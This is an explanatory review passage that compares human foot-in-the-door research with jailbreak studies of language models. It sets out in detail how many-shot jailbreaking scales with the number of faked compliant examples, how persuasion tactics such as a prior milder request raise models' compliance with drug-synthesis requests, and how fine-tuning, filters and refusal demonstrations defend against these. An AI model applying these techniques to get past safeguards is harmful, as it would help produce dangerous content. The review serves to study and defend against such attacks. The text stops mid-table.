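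This is the best direct evidence for self-perception, but it doesn't prove that feeling altruistic led people to help. People were randomly assigned to receive the dollar or the label, but how altruistic they felt afterwards was not randomly assigned, so anything else that affected both the ratings and the helping would produce the same statistics. A dollar may also make a petition feel like a transaction, or make its organisers look a little desperate, and either could put people off a food drive for the same cause.

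### When the self-image changes and behaviour doesn't

Gorassini and Olson (1995) had already looked for the same link and failed to find it. In two experiments, they changed how helpful participants thought themselves. Participants rated themselves as more helpful when the small favour brought social approval. In the second experiment, they rated themselves as less helpful when they learned that everybody else was doing the favour too, as one would expect from Bem's rule about outside reasons. But these ratings did not predict who agreed to the large request.

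One self-rating did predict compliance. Before the experiments began, women rated themselves as more helpful than men did, and they also complied more. A long-standing view of oneself may therefore guide behaviour even when a change to that view half an hour earlier does not. The ratings could also have been a proxy for other differences between the men and the women.

Cialdini and Goldstein suggest that the two sets of experiments disagree because their methods differed. Gorassini and Olson had the same experimenter make both requests within a short time. That arrangement backfired for Chartrand and colleagues, and resentment at being asked twice could have hidden any effect of the new self-image. Burger and Caldwell waited two days, had a different caller make the second request, and used somewhat more sensitive measures of self-perception.

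A harder problem for the theory is that nobody has established which belief about the self is supposed to change. In Burger and Caldwell's experiment, later helping correlated with only one part of the helpfulness scale, providing support, and not with volunteering or feeling compassion. Gorassini and Olson found that a strong version of the technique made people see themselves as more helpful but not more submissive. Dolinski found the reverse in an experiment published in 2000. People who had tried to do the first favour rated themselves as more submissive but no more altruistic, whether or not they had succeeded. With several scales to choose from, some will correlate with compliance by chance.

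Dillard tested a different part of the theory in a field experiment, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990). He varied the size of the first favour and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it, because under the theory, bigger favours and completed ones should have a stronger effect. Neither factor was related to people's attitudes or to their answer to the second request. Dillard concluded that the strict version of self-perception theory fails, but that people may still draw some looser inference about themselves from having agreed at all. Freedman and Fraser's borderline difference between agreeing and performing isn't strong enough to overturn this.

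### Who responds to the technique

In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) tested whether some people are more open to the effect than others. They had some students sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless, then telephoned all the students a few days later about a food drive. Students with a clear and stable picture of themselves were more likely to help if they had signed the letter, while students without one were less likely to help if they had signed. The pattern held in a second study with another charity, and changes in self-ratings matched it in a third.

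Burger and Guadagno count this as support for self-perception because a self-concept that comes readily to mind is easier to alter. But it fits poorly with Bem's account, in which people learn about themselves from their behaviour when their inner knowledge is weak. By that account, students who are unsure of themselves should learn the most from signing a letter. The theory could still explain the result if a new belief about oneself needs an organised self-image to attach to, but that assumption is an addition to Bem.

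Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured the wish to be consistent directly, using a questionnaire called the Preference for Consistency scale. They found that only people with high scores behaved as consistency theories predict, including in foot-in-the-door experiments. In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) found that low scorers became less likely to grant the next request when the researchers drew their attention to how helpful they had just been. These people may actively prefer not to repeat their past behavior.

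These findings suggest that self-perception and consistency are better seen as two parts of one process than as competing explanations. People who conclude that they are helpful must also want their behaviour to match that conclusion before it leads them to help, and not everybody does. This would explain how Gorassini and Olson could raise people's opinion of their own helpfulness without making them more likely to help.

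### The days between the requests

In *People in a freezer*, Dolinski questions whether a change in self-image lasts long enough to explain why people agree to the second request. Researchers have left an average of 4.4 days between the two requests, but Burger and Caldwell measured self-image within minutes, and studies that measured it later, such as the next day, did not detect a change. The questionnaire itself might even create the effect by making people think about their character when they otherwise wouldn't.

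Other people also ask participants for things in the meantime. To find out how often, Dolinski had twelve women at his university in Warsaw keep a diary for four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day, from telling someone the time to lending money, and granted 76% of them. In a second study, six women and six men spent three days sending a text message after each request. They received an average of 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%.

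At those rates, a participant would receive 40 to 50 other requests in 4.4 days and refuse 10 to 20 of them. If each favour made her think herself helpful and each refusal undid that, her self-image would swing all day, but research finds that self-image is stable. Dolinski's title refers to a freezer because the self-perception account works only if nobody asks participants for anything else during the interval.

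Dolinski's objection is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. The control group receives the same daily requests, and random assignment spreads them evenly, so they add noise without favouring either group. The first request therefore has to matter only slightly more than an ordinary one. Agreeing to help a stranger with a public cause is less routine than lending notes to a classmate, and people may learn more about themselves from it. The second request can also remind people of the first, especially when both concern the same cause. Dolinski anticipates this point about reminders and replies that Freedman and Fraser found a strong effect even when the two requests had little in common. His own data come from 24 students, too few to show much about how often people in general receive requests, though it would be surprising if most people received none.

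The commitment explanation holds up better against the freezer argument. If a woman has promised something to a particular group, she is still bound by that promise after refusing a colleague on Wednesday. But commitment explains her agreeing to a second request only if that request falls under the first commitment, and signing a petition about litter is not a promise to display a road-safety sign.

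### Several processes at once

In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) reviewed the experiments and several meta-analyses and identified six processes that a first request can trigger: self-perception, commitment, the desire for consistency, conformity, the causes people assign to behaviour, and psychological reactance, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. Each can affect the answer to the second request, but not all of them make compliance more likely.

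Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, works against the foot-in-the-door effect. The norm of reciprocity also works against it when the same person asks again at once, since someone who has just received a favour is not entitled to another. Conformity can strengthen or weaken the effect. A participant who hears that most people refuse may refuse too, even if signing an initial petition has improved her opinion of herself.

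On this view, the processes partly cancel out, and the size of the effect is what remains. When compliance doesn't change in an experiment, there may be no process at work, or two strong ones working in opposite directions. This can explain the many null and reversed results in Beaman's collection. But six processes can be combined to explain almost any result after the fact, so the explanation is only informative if we can predict which process will dominate. Burger tried to identify the conditions that favour the effect. He concluded that people comply more with the second request when they have carried out the first one or at least tried to, and less when the first was so large that nearly everyone refused it. The first conclusion conflicts with Dillard's field experiment, though Burger's meta-analysis draws on many more people.

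### What each account predicts

Human experiments have rarely separated doing something from reading that one has done it, because participants always know whether they performed the first act. With a language model, researchers can easily separate the two by scripting the earlier replies. The predictions about authorship below therefore come from the logic of each theory, while the others have at least some human evidence for or against them.

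| Condition | Self-perception | Commitment and consistency | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The person must believe the first act was her own. Another person's act tells her about that person. | She must have taken the position herself, or accept it as hers. | She must feel responsible for the act. |
| Free choice | Necessary. Obeying an order reveals little about character. | Strengthens the commitment. A forced promise binds weakly. | Necessary. Having had no choice excuses the act. |
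| Outside justification | Payment or pressure weakens the effect or removes it. | Payment weakens the sense of having chosen, but a public promise can still bind. | A good enough reason relieves the discomfort, so the effect weakens. |
| Size of the first act | The larger the favour, the stronger the effect, provided the person grants it. | The more effort the act took, the more it binds. | The effect grows with the conflict between the act and the person's beliefs. |
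| Earlier refusal | Lowers later compliance, unless anybody would have refused. | Lowers compliance with similar requests. A concession from the same requester can outweigh this. | Raises compliance if the person wants to make up for refusing, and lowers it if she decides that the cause was a poor one. |

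## Many-shot jailbreaking and how it grows with the number of examples

The theories about people all start from something a person has done, and an experimenter can't invent that history. Anil and colleagues could, because they wrote the target model's earlier compliance themselves and included as many examples as they liked. Their 2024 paper is mostly about Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, but it remains the fullest account of how the effect grows and which features of the examples matter.

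### What the experimenters did

Anil and colleagues built three collections of questions and answers. The misuse collection contains about 10,000 questions that break AI companies' usage policies, divided into four categories. The personality collection has yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The insults collection pairs 568 ordinary questions, on subjects such as cooking or buying a guitar, with abusive answers.

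The researchers drew each prompt's examples at random from a collection and usually ended the prompt with a new question from the same collection. To compare different numbers of shots, they removed examples from the start of the longest prompt and kept the final question the same. A difference in results between 8 and 128 shots therefore can't come from one set of final questions being easier.

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0. The tests on personality questions also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. The tests excluded Google's models, which did not give access to the probabilities that one of the two measures requires.

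The simpler measure is the rate of harmful replies. The target model writes an answer, and a copy of Claude 2.0, given a dozen labelled examples, classifies it as a refusal or not. This automatic judge was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled replies. For the other measure, negative log-likelihood, the researchers take an existing harmful answer, rather than one the target model writes, and calculate how probable it is as that model's next reply.

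### How often the model complied

These are the rates of harmful replies from Claude 2.0 on the misuse questions:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
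| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All the published rates are multiples of 1/256, so a rate of 0.4% means one harmful reply out of 256. The model almost never complied when the prompt contained eight or fewer shots. With more shots, the rate rose in every category, and it was still rising at 205 shots, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

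The paper's headline claim, that the attack fails with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, fits some of the collections better than others. At 205 shots, Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent questions and about a quarter of the deceptive ones. On the personality questions, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time after more than 128 shots. Insults needed far fewer examples, with about 8 shots taking the rate past 50% and 256 taking it past 90%.

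The insult examples don't fit the foot-in-the-door comparison well. The users in them ask ordinary questions, so the assistant isn't granting a harmful request when it insults them. The model still picks up the behaviour, and from fewer examples than it needs to start answering misuse questions. Agreeing to earlier requests can't explain this, but a broader tendency to stay consistent with past behaviour might.

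A separate group within the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark, using 200 harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of them. The most successful earlier method in the comparison had a 2% success rate.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the second measure follows a simple formula:

expected negative log-likelihood = *C n*^(−*a*) + *K*.

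The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, averaged over many questions. Lower values mean that harmful answers are more likely. On the right, *n* is the number of shots. The curve starts at *C* + *K* with one shot, falls at a rate set by the exponent *a*, and approaches the floor *K* without crossing it. If *K* is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −*a*, and *C* gives its intercept, the height at one shot.

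As an invented example, let *C* = 8, *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, so that the value is 8 divided by the square root of *n*. The last column converts the value for *C* = 8 into a probability, assuming that the harmful answer is a single word.

| Shots | Value with *C* = 8 | Value with *C* = 16 | Probability of the answer with *C* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 13.5% |
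| 64 | 1 | 2 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 60.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 77.9% |

With *a* = 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number of shots needed to reach the same value. In general, multiplying *C* by *m* multiplies the necessary shots by *m*^(1/*a*). Lowering the exponent *a* has a much greater effect on long prompts. With *C* = 8 and *a* = 0.25, the value is still 2 after 256 shots and reaches 0.5 only after 65,536. With an exponent of zero, adding examples would make no difference. A developer could also try to raise *K*, because with *K* = 1 no number of examples would bring the value below 1.

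The formula has no finite value at zero shots, although researchers often read the intercept as a sign of how the model behaves without examples. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues therefore fit a modified version that stays finite at zero shots, *C*(1 + *n*/*n*ₒ)^(−*a*) + *K*, where *n*ₒ is another constant estimated from the data. On the psychopathy questions, this version describes the first few shots well.

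### Why the curve is not a success rate

Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable one exact answer is. For Claude 2.0 on the misuse questions, it was roughly between 400 and 560 for prompts of up to 64 shots. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 400 means a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet at 64 shots the model gave harmful replies to about a third of the questions in three of the four categories. The two results are compatible because any exact wording of a long answer is very improbable, and the model can comply in many other wordings.

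The two measures are closer when the answers are one word long. In the invented example, the negative log-likelihood falls steadily, halving each time the number of shots quadruples, but the probability of the answer stays near zero for the first few shots and then rises sharply. The real success rates have a similar shape, so the near-zero rates up to eight shots may hide a steady change too small to show up in 256 replies. These results do not point to a particular number of examples at which the model stops refusing.

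The conversion in the table applies only to a single question. An average of logarithms gives a lot of weight to questions on which the harmful answer is extremely unlikely, so two sets of questions with the same average can have different success rates.

One shot left Claude 2.0's compliance below 1%, whereas one small favour raises human compliance by about 15 points on average. But the people in those experiments often start from a compliance rate of 20% or more, while the model starts near zero, where even a tenfold increase is hard to see. Psychologists have no equivalent of the second measure, because they can count how many householders agree but can't measure how close a refuser came to agreeing.

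### Swapping the labels

A many-shot prompt presents another model's answers as the target's own. Anil and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the speaker labels in prompts from the insults collection. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the intercept considerably but left the exponent about the same. The altered prompts seemed to work slightly better than the originals, possibly because the model's safety training had not included such formats.

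Swapping the labels attributes the abusive answers to the user. If the model were being consistent with its own earlier statements, we would expect the effect to shrink when those statements are labeled as someone else's. But measurements of the model's internal activity make this result harder to interpret. The researchers first measured how this activity differs between user and assistant labels, averaged over 1,000 conversations. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit.

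Within a few exchanges, the activity at the new labels came to resemble the activity at the correct old ones, even in conversations that the assistant opened, an order the model would not have seen in training. The model evidently infers who is speaking from the content. It may do the same when the labels are swapped, in which case it would still attribute the abusive answers to the assistant. The effect clearly doesn't depend on the official label, but it is unclear from this experiment whether the effect would persist if the model attributed the earlier answers to another speaker.

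### Narrow and varied examples

In another test, the final questions all asked for help with deception. Examples from the discrimination category alone had no effect, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. For final questions in most other categories, leaving out examples from the question's own category made the attack somewhat less effective, but compliance still rose with the number of examples. The HarmBench results were similar, and examples from the matching category helped most when there were few examples.

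In Freedman and Fraser's study, a single petition about litter was enough to make residents more receptive to a road-safety sign. But with Claude 2.0, the effect of the examples did not transfer from one harmful subject to another until they covered several subjects. A simple habit of answering instead of refusing should have transferred from discrimination to deception too, so repetition can't be all that matters. The account based on inference can explain this, because varied answers are better evidence that a speaker will answer anything.

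### Larger models and harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes. The larger models had higher exponents, and the attack needed fewer examples to reach the same chance of success against them. This is worrying because larger models are usually more capable and could do more damage.

Larger models learn faster from examples on some tasks, but perhaps not on all. On two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems, results from an older family of models fit a formula in which model size changes the level of the curve but not its exponent, which measures how fast a model learns from examples. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

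The same kind of curve appears with harmless material. The researchers tested the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its training as an assistant, on six ordinary benchmarks covering logic, trivia and common sense. As the number of worked examples grew, the negative log-likelihood of the target answers again followed a power law. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that many-shot jailbreaking is a special case of in-context learning. If the same process produces both curves, explaining the jailbreak does not require a favour or pressure to be consistent, since a trivia question involves neither.

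Similar curves are only indirect evidence of a shared process, because quite different mechanisms can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues analyzed one such mechanism in a simplified mathematical model, where a component of the network summarizes each example and passes on the average. As the number of examples, *n*, grows, the average stabilizes, and the gap between the chance of a harmful answer and its final level shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Averaging alone can therefore produce a power law with an exponent of 1.

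They did not test whether real models work like this. The misuse curves also look much flatter than 1/*n*. If *K* is zero, a fall from 560 to 400 over 64 shots would mean an exponent below 0.1, so the simplified model could match the curves only if *K* were large. But if ordinary learning from examples does use the same mechanism, it will be hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging that ability.

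### Training against the attack

Developers normally train refusal through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Anil and colleagues measured the power law repeatedly during both kinds of training. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but the exponent did not fall. In the invented example, the rise in the intercept corresponds to the change from *C* = 8 to *C* = 16.

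Anthropic then trained the model on the attack itself, pairing prompts of up to ten shots with safe replies, and tested it on prompts of up to 30 shots. Again the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts gave the same result, and neither kind of training noticeably changed *K*. Anthropic concluded that such training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

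The delay could still be long, because with an exponent of 0.1, doubling *C* would multiply the number of shots needed by 1,024, and most context windows couldn't hold that many. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough for models with limited context, but they object that an attacker can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, some of which lower the intercept again.

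Ackerman and Panickssery, one of whom also worked on the original study, got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. Half of the attacks used made-up speaker labels instead of the official ones. The researchers also tested a filter that removes official labels from user input, so an attacker has to invent others.

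They built one collection of insults and three of harmful questions, numbered 1 to 3 here. They trained on material from the insults and collection 1. The table shows the share of replies after 48 shots (28 for collection 3) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Collection | Original model | Original model with filter | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
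| Harmful questions 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also changed the exponent, unlike the earlier training. Extra shots no longer made bad answers more likely on the insults and two of the harmful collections. The improvement was large, but extra shots still made bad answers more likely on collection 1, so fine-tuning only raised the number needed for the model to fail there. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on that collection at about 256 shots, in a prompt four times longer than the 8,192 tokens their setup allowed.

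They attribute the flatter slope to the made-up labels in the training data, and think the model would not have learned to resist unfamiliar formats without them. The filter's success is less reassuring, since they point out that a small model may resist the relabelled attack only because it can't follow the new labels, and that a larger model might be able to. Claude 2.0 could follow them when Anil's team changed its labels.

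The side effects were mixed. The fine-tuned model could still learn a number pattern from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original model. But when the judges compared the two models' replies in ordinary conversations, they preferred the original's more than twice as often.

In an experiment that bears more directly on commitment, Ackerman and Panickssery also altered the model's internal activity to mark which text came from the user and which from the model itself. They hoped the model would then stop treating the harmful answers as its own. Weak alterations had no effect, and strong ones disrupted the jailbreak but also the model's normal processing. The method may never have given the model a usable signal of who wrote what, so its failure is poor evidence about whether treating the answers as its own matters.

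### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A defender can also add text to the prompt instead of changing the model. Anil and colleagues put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, in front of an attack with 205 shots. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 54%. When they instead put a warning before the attack and a shorter one after the final question, the rate fell to 2%.

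The first result is compatible with a model that weighs one kind of example against the other, because the 205 harmful answers far outnumbered the twenty refusals. The second result is harder to explain this way, because the warning was not an example, yet it had more effect than all 205 harmful answers. The researchers did not measure how often the warning also made the model refuse harmless requests.

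Position may account for much of the difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues placed a single example of a refusal at different points in the prompt and tested the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it among the harmful shots, and 4.2% with it after the final question. The paper gives 32 shots for this test, but elsewhere reports the same 63.5% for 64 shots.

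Placing the refusal after the question does not seem to make the model continue refusing regardless of what the user asked. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested safety instructions in the system prompt, the developer's text at the start of a conversation, against four jailbreaks of other kinds. The instructions worked well in short contexts but became less effective as the researchers added padding, until the model did worse with them than without them. Defences that adjusted the model's internal activity at every token remained effective. Anil's warning may have still worked at 205 shots because half of it was right next to the final question.

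### Results on later models

Many-shot jailbreaking still worked on several later models, though usually less often. Anthropic tested it for the May 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a public report on the two models' safety tests. In one evaluation taken from the original research, Opus 4 complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice after a many-shot prompt. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3, had almost the same rate, so newer training had not clearly improved results on this test. Anthropic said its precautions against the most serious misuse include safeguards outside the model.

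In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot prompts on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before they reply. The prompts succeeded on fewer than 5% of misuse questions, and on up to 25% after the researchers reworded the questions. OpenAI had not trained either model to resist the attack.

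The researchers also used arithmetic, where right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart. They filled part of the prompt with examples of deliberately wrong answers and told the model to ignore that part. More examples made the model more likely to copy the error. But at any given prompt length, the error rate fell towards zero as the model spent more time reasoning. In some tests the error rate rose first, apparently because a model that reasons very little can't work out a complicated wrong answer either.

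Longer reasoning brought no such benefit on the misuse questions. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules. Their results suggest that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule despite a long run of contrary examples, but helps less when the rule is vague.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested more recent models from other companies. The attack succeeded more often as the number of examples grew, reaching 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots. The refusal example at the end of the prompt kept the rate at or below 2.1% on Gemini and 2.5% on DeepSeek. None of these tests covers the newest models, so they don't show how well the latest training works.

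The same paper compares many-shot prompts with escalating conversations. On GPT-4o, a prompt with 32 harmful shots succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests, while an escalating attack succeeded on 46.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10.5% and 57.0%. The escalating attack, which more closely resembles a foot-in-the-door procedure, was more effective on both models, though a longer many-shot prompt might have narrowed the gap.

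## The view that models respond to commitment as people do

Robert Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency is one of the main explanations of the foot-in-the-door effect. He tested the principle on language models with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In their experiments, a model first answered an easy request and then received a related one that it often refuses. Compliance rose steeply, and the researchers think this is because models have picked up human habits. A single earlier exchange changes fewer things than a long escalating conversation does, so the cause of the rise is easier to identify.

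### What "parahuman" means

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, describe language models as "parahuman", meaning they act "in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behavior". They accept that models have no consciousness or subjective experience, but claim that a model behaves as if it felt embarrassment or wanted to protect its self-esteem, so people who understand persuasion can often predict what it will do. On this view, a model can respond to commitment without feeling any pressure to be consistent.

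Meincke and colleagues trace this behaviour to both phases of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text from books, websites and conversations, where people tend to follow through on what they have begun, and a reminder of someone's earlier support often comes just before a matching request. Such a model should be more likely to agree after granting a small favour. In the second phase, human raters reward replies that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. The researchers suggest that this inadvertently teaches the model to give in to social pressure as well, since socially competent people often do.

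They offer this as the most plausible account and say that they don't know exactly why persuasion works. They couldn't test this account in either study, because both used only finished commercial models. A test might compare a model before and after it is trained on human ratings.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that a model is more likely to do something if it is told that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits an origin in human text, which contains many examples of people following other people and few of anyone following a poll of chatbots. But the observation is about conformity rather than commitment, and the article gives no figures for it.

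### The preliminary study

The 2025 study used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and two objectionable requests: to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, which include commitment, the researchers wrote a version of each request that used the principle and a control version that didn't. They ran every combination 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. On average, the model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a principle.

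Commitment had the largest effect. After an easier request of the same kind and a compliant answer, GPT-4o mini complied with the objectionable request in all 2,000 conversations. When the researchers made the objectionable request alone, the model produced the insult 18.8% of the time and the drug instructions 0.7% of the time. When they then tried three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of the seven principles fell from 39 percentage points to 28, but commitment still raised compliance more reliably than any other principle.

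A pilot study with the larger GPT-4o gave weaker results. In 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, the model either always complied without persuasion or never complied at all. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

### Three newer models

The main study, published in May 2026, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reason before they reply but are smaller than the best models from the same companies. This time every objectionable request was for help with making a regulated substance. The researchers started from official US lists, ran a pilot on every candidate, and chose six substances from different pharmacological categories that the models sometimes explained how to make and sometimes refused to. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total.

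An automatic judge graded replies on a three-level scale. A reply that named ingredients but withheld quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance. The headline rates include partial compliance, so they are higher than the share of replies with complete instructions. Two human raters graded a sample of 70 conversations and largely agreed with the judge (correlation of about 0.73). The grades measure how much detail a reply contains, not whether it is correct.

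Compliance rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% with persuasion. The effect varied widely between principles:

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority (an expert asks) | 25% | 35% | 10 |
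| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour to return) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment accounted for a third of the overall effect. Without it, the average increase would have been about 12 percentage points instead of 16. Commitment had a large effect on more than one model. Jordan reports that it raised compliance on GPT-5 mini from 32.7% to 65.8%, which means that the other two models rose from about 54% to 92% on average. Studies of escalating conversations, including two explicitly framed as foot-in-the-door (Wang et al., 2024; Weng et al., 2025), also report high success rates.

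The newer models were harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini's smaller size and lack of reasoning, and to the easier request for an insult. The newer models' written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and in one case included the remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". Because persuasion still worked, the researchers conclude that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. Meincke told the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely.

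The experiment can't show how much reasoning helps, because the models reasoned in every condition. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it replies, had already shown a smaller average increase than these three models. The two averages come from different requests and prompts, so the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

### How much depends on the wording

Meincke and colleagues warn that their results do not rank the principles. They wrote the prompts for each principle separately, and in the 2025 study they adjusted them to avoid compliance rates near 0% or 100%. A different appeal to authority might have produced more compliance than commitment did. Jordan similarly concludes that a technique's rank depends on how experimenters build it and which models they choose.

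The control conversations, which were supposed to contain no persuasion, show how sensitive the models are to wording. The same three models received requests for the same six substances under every principle, yet the control rates range from 19% to 57%, a gap slightly larger than the effect of commitment.

This also affects the general claim that persuasion works. In the researchers' published example, the control for commitment is the objectionable question alone. If they did the same for all six substances, the plain question got 47% compliance, more than the persuasive versions for unity, authority, reciprocity and liking. Those four principles raised compliance only relative to controls whose added framing seems to have lowered it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the request seemed to come from a stranger and 66% when it seemed to come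 from a sister. The stranger framing may account for part of that gap by lowering compliance.

Commitment avoids this problem, because 83% is well above the rate for the plain question. But its control has no earlier exchange, so the two conditions differ in the length of the conversation, the information in it and whether there is an earlier answer to imitate, as well as in whether the model appears to have complied before.

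The large number of conversations makes the percentages precise for these models, substances and prompts, but provides little evidence about other wordings.

### What the first exchange supplies

The 2025 study's control prompts for reciprocity and scarcity can partly substitute for the missing control. They also had an earlier exchange, so we can compare them with the plain request and the commitment treatment.

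| What came before the request to GPT-4o mini | Insult | Regulated drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| An exchange on an unrelated subject and a small favour from the user | 12.2% | 85.4% |
| An exchange in which the model agreed to help with an unnamed task | 13.2% | 47.9% |
| An easier request of the same kind and a compliant answer | 100% | 100% |

The drug result is weak evidence for commitment, despite how spectacular it looks. An unrelated conversation, in which the model had granted nothing similar, raised compliance most of the way from 0.7% to 100%. The control prompt for liking reached 99.9% with no earlier exchange. GPT-4o mini refused the plain drug question, but evidently almost any change of wording could make it comply.

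The insult result is better evidence, even though the increase was smaller. The two other exchanges left compliance slightly below the rate for the plain request, and only the milder insult raised it to 100%, so earlier conversations don't all have the same effect. But a milder insult also makes clear that the user is joking and shows what a suitable reply looks like, and either could make the second insult seem harmless.

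In the third row, the model made something close to a pure promise, since it said it would help before it knew what the task was. People who make such a promise often feel bound by it. With the promise, compliance was much higher on the drug request but not on the insult, which is hard to explain if the model is simply keeping its word. The final requests were otherwise worded similarly, though the user had also mentioned that there was no hurry.

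One comparison in the 2026 study is more favourable to the commitment view. In the published example for reciprocity, the user answers an easier related question and then makes the objectionable request. In the commitment example, the model answers that same easier question. Both conversations therefore contain information about a related substance, but compliance was 83% when the model had given the answer and only 24% to 31% when the user had.

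If the prompts for the other substances followed the same pattern, the topic and the information alone can't explain the commitment effect. Jordan's harmless first question also suggests this, because it shared a topic with the final request but lowered compliance. The comparison is imperfect, because a user who already has drug instructions may look suspicious, and in the reciprocity prompts the model had no earlier turn. It also doesn't separate commitment from inference, because an answer from the assistant, unlike one from the user, is evidence about how the assistant behaves.

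In a related dispute, critics attributed GPT-4o's apparent cognitive dissonance to "context window effects". Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) defended the finding with new data in *Reply to Cummins et al*.

### Whether the model wrote the first answer

Theories of commitment in people require the first act to be the person's own. Jordan describes the commitment treatment in the 2026 study as "built on scripted prior compliance", meaning the researchers put the first compliant answer into the conversation. The 2025 paper describes an intermediate method for reciprocity and scarcity, in which its researchers had GPT-4o mini produce the first reply once and then reused that reply in every conversation. It doesn't state how they obtained the first answer for commitment.

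Fixing the answer either way avoids dropping conversations in which the model refuses the easier request, but it also gives the model no chance to refuse that request in the conversations that were counted. The increase to 83% is therefore evidence about the effect of a compliant answer labelled as the model's own, and it may not show that deciding to comply makes any difference. For a model with no memory outside the context, receiving such an answer may be equivalent to having decided to comply, but the experiment relies on this assumption without testing it.

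### How the effect compares with the human one

Meincke and colleagues described the effects in their 2025 study as an order of magnitude larger than those typical of social science. Converting percentages into correlations gives a more specific comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect. The percentages for Dillard's average assume that half of all participants comply.

| Experiment | Without the first request | With it | *r* |
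|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human studies (Dillard and colleagues) | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Household inventory, performance group | 22.2% | 52.8% | 0.32 |
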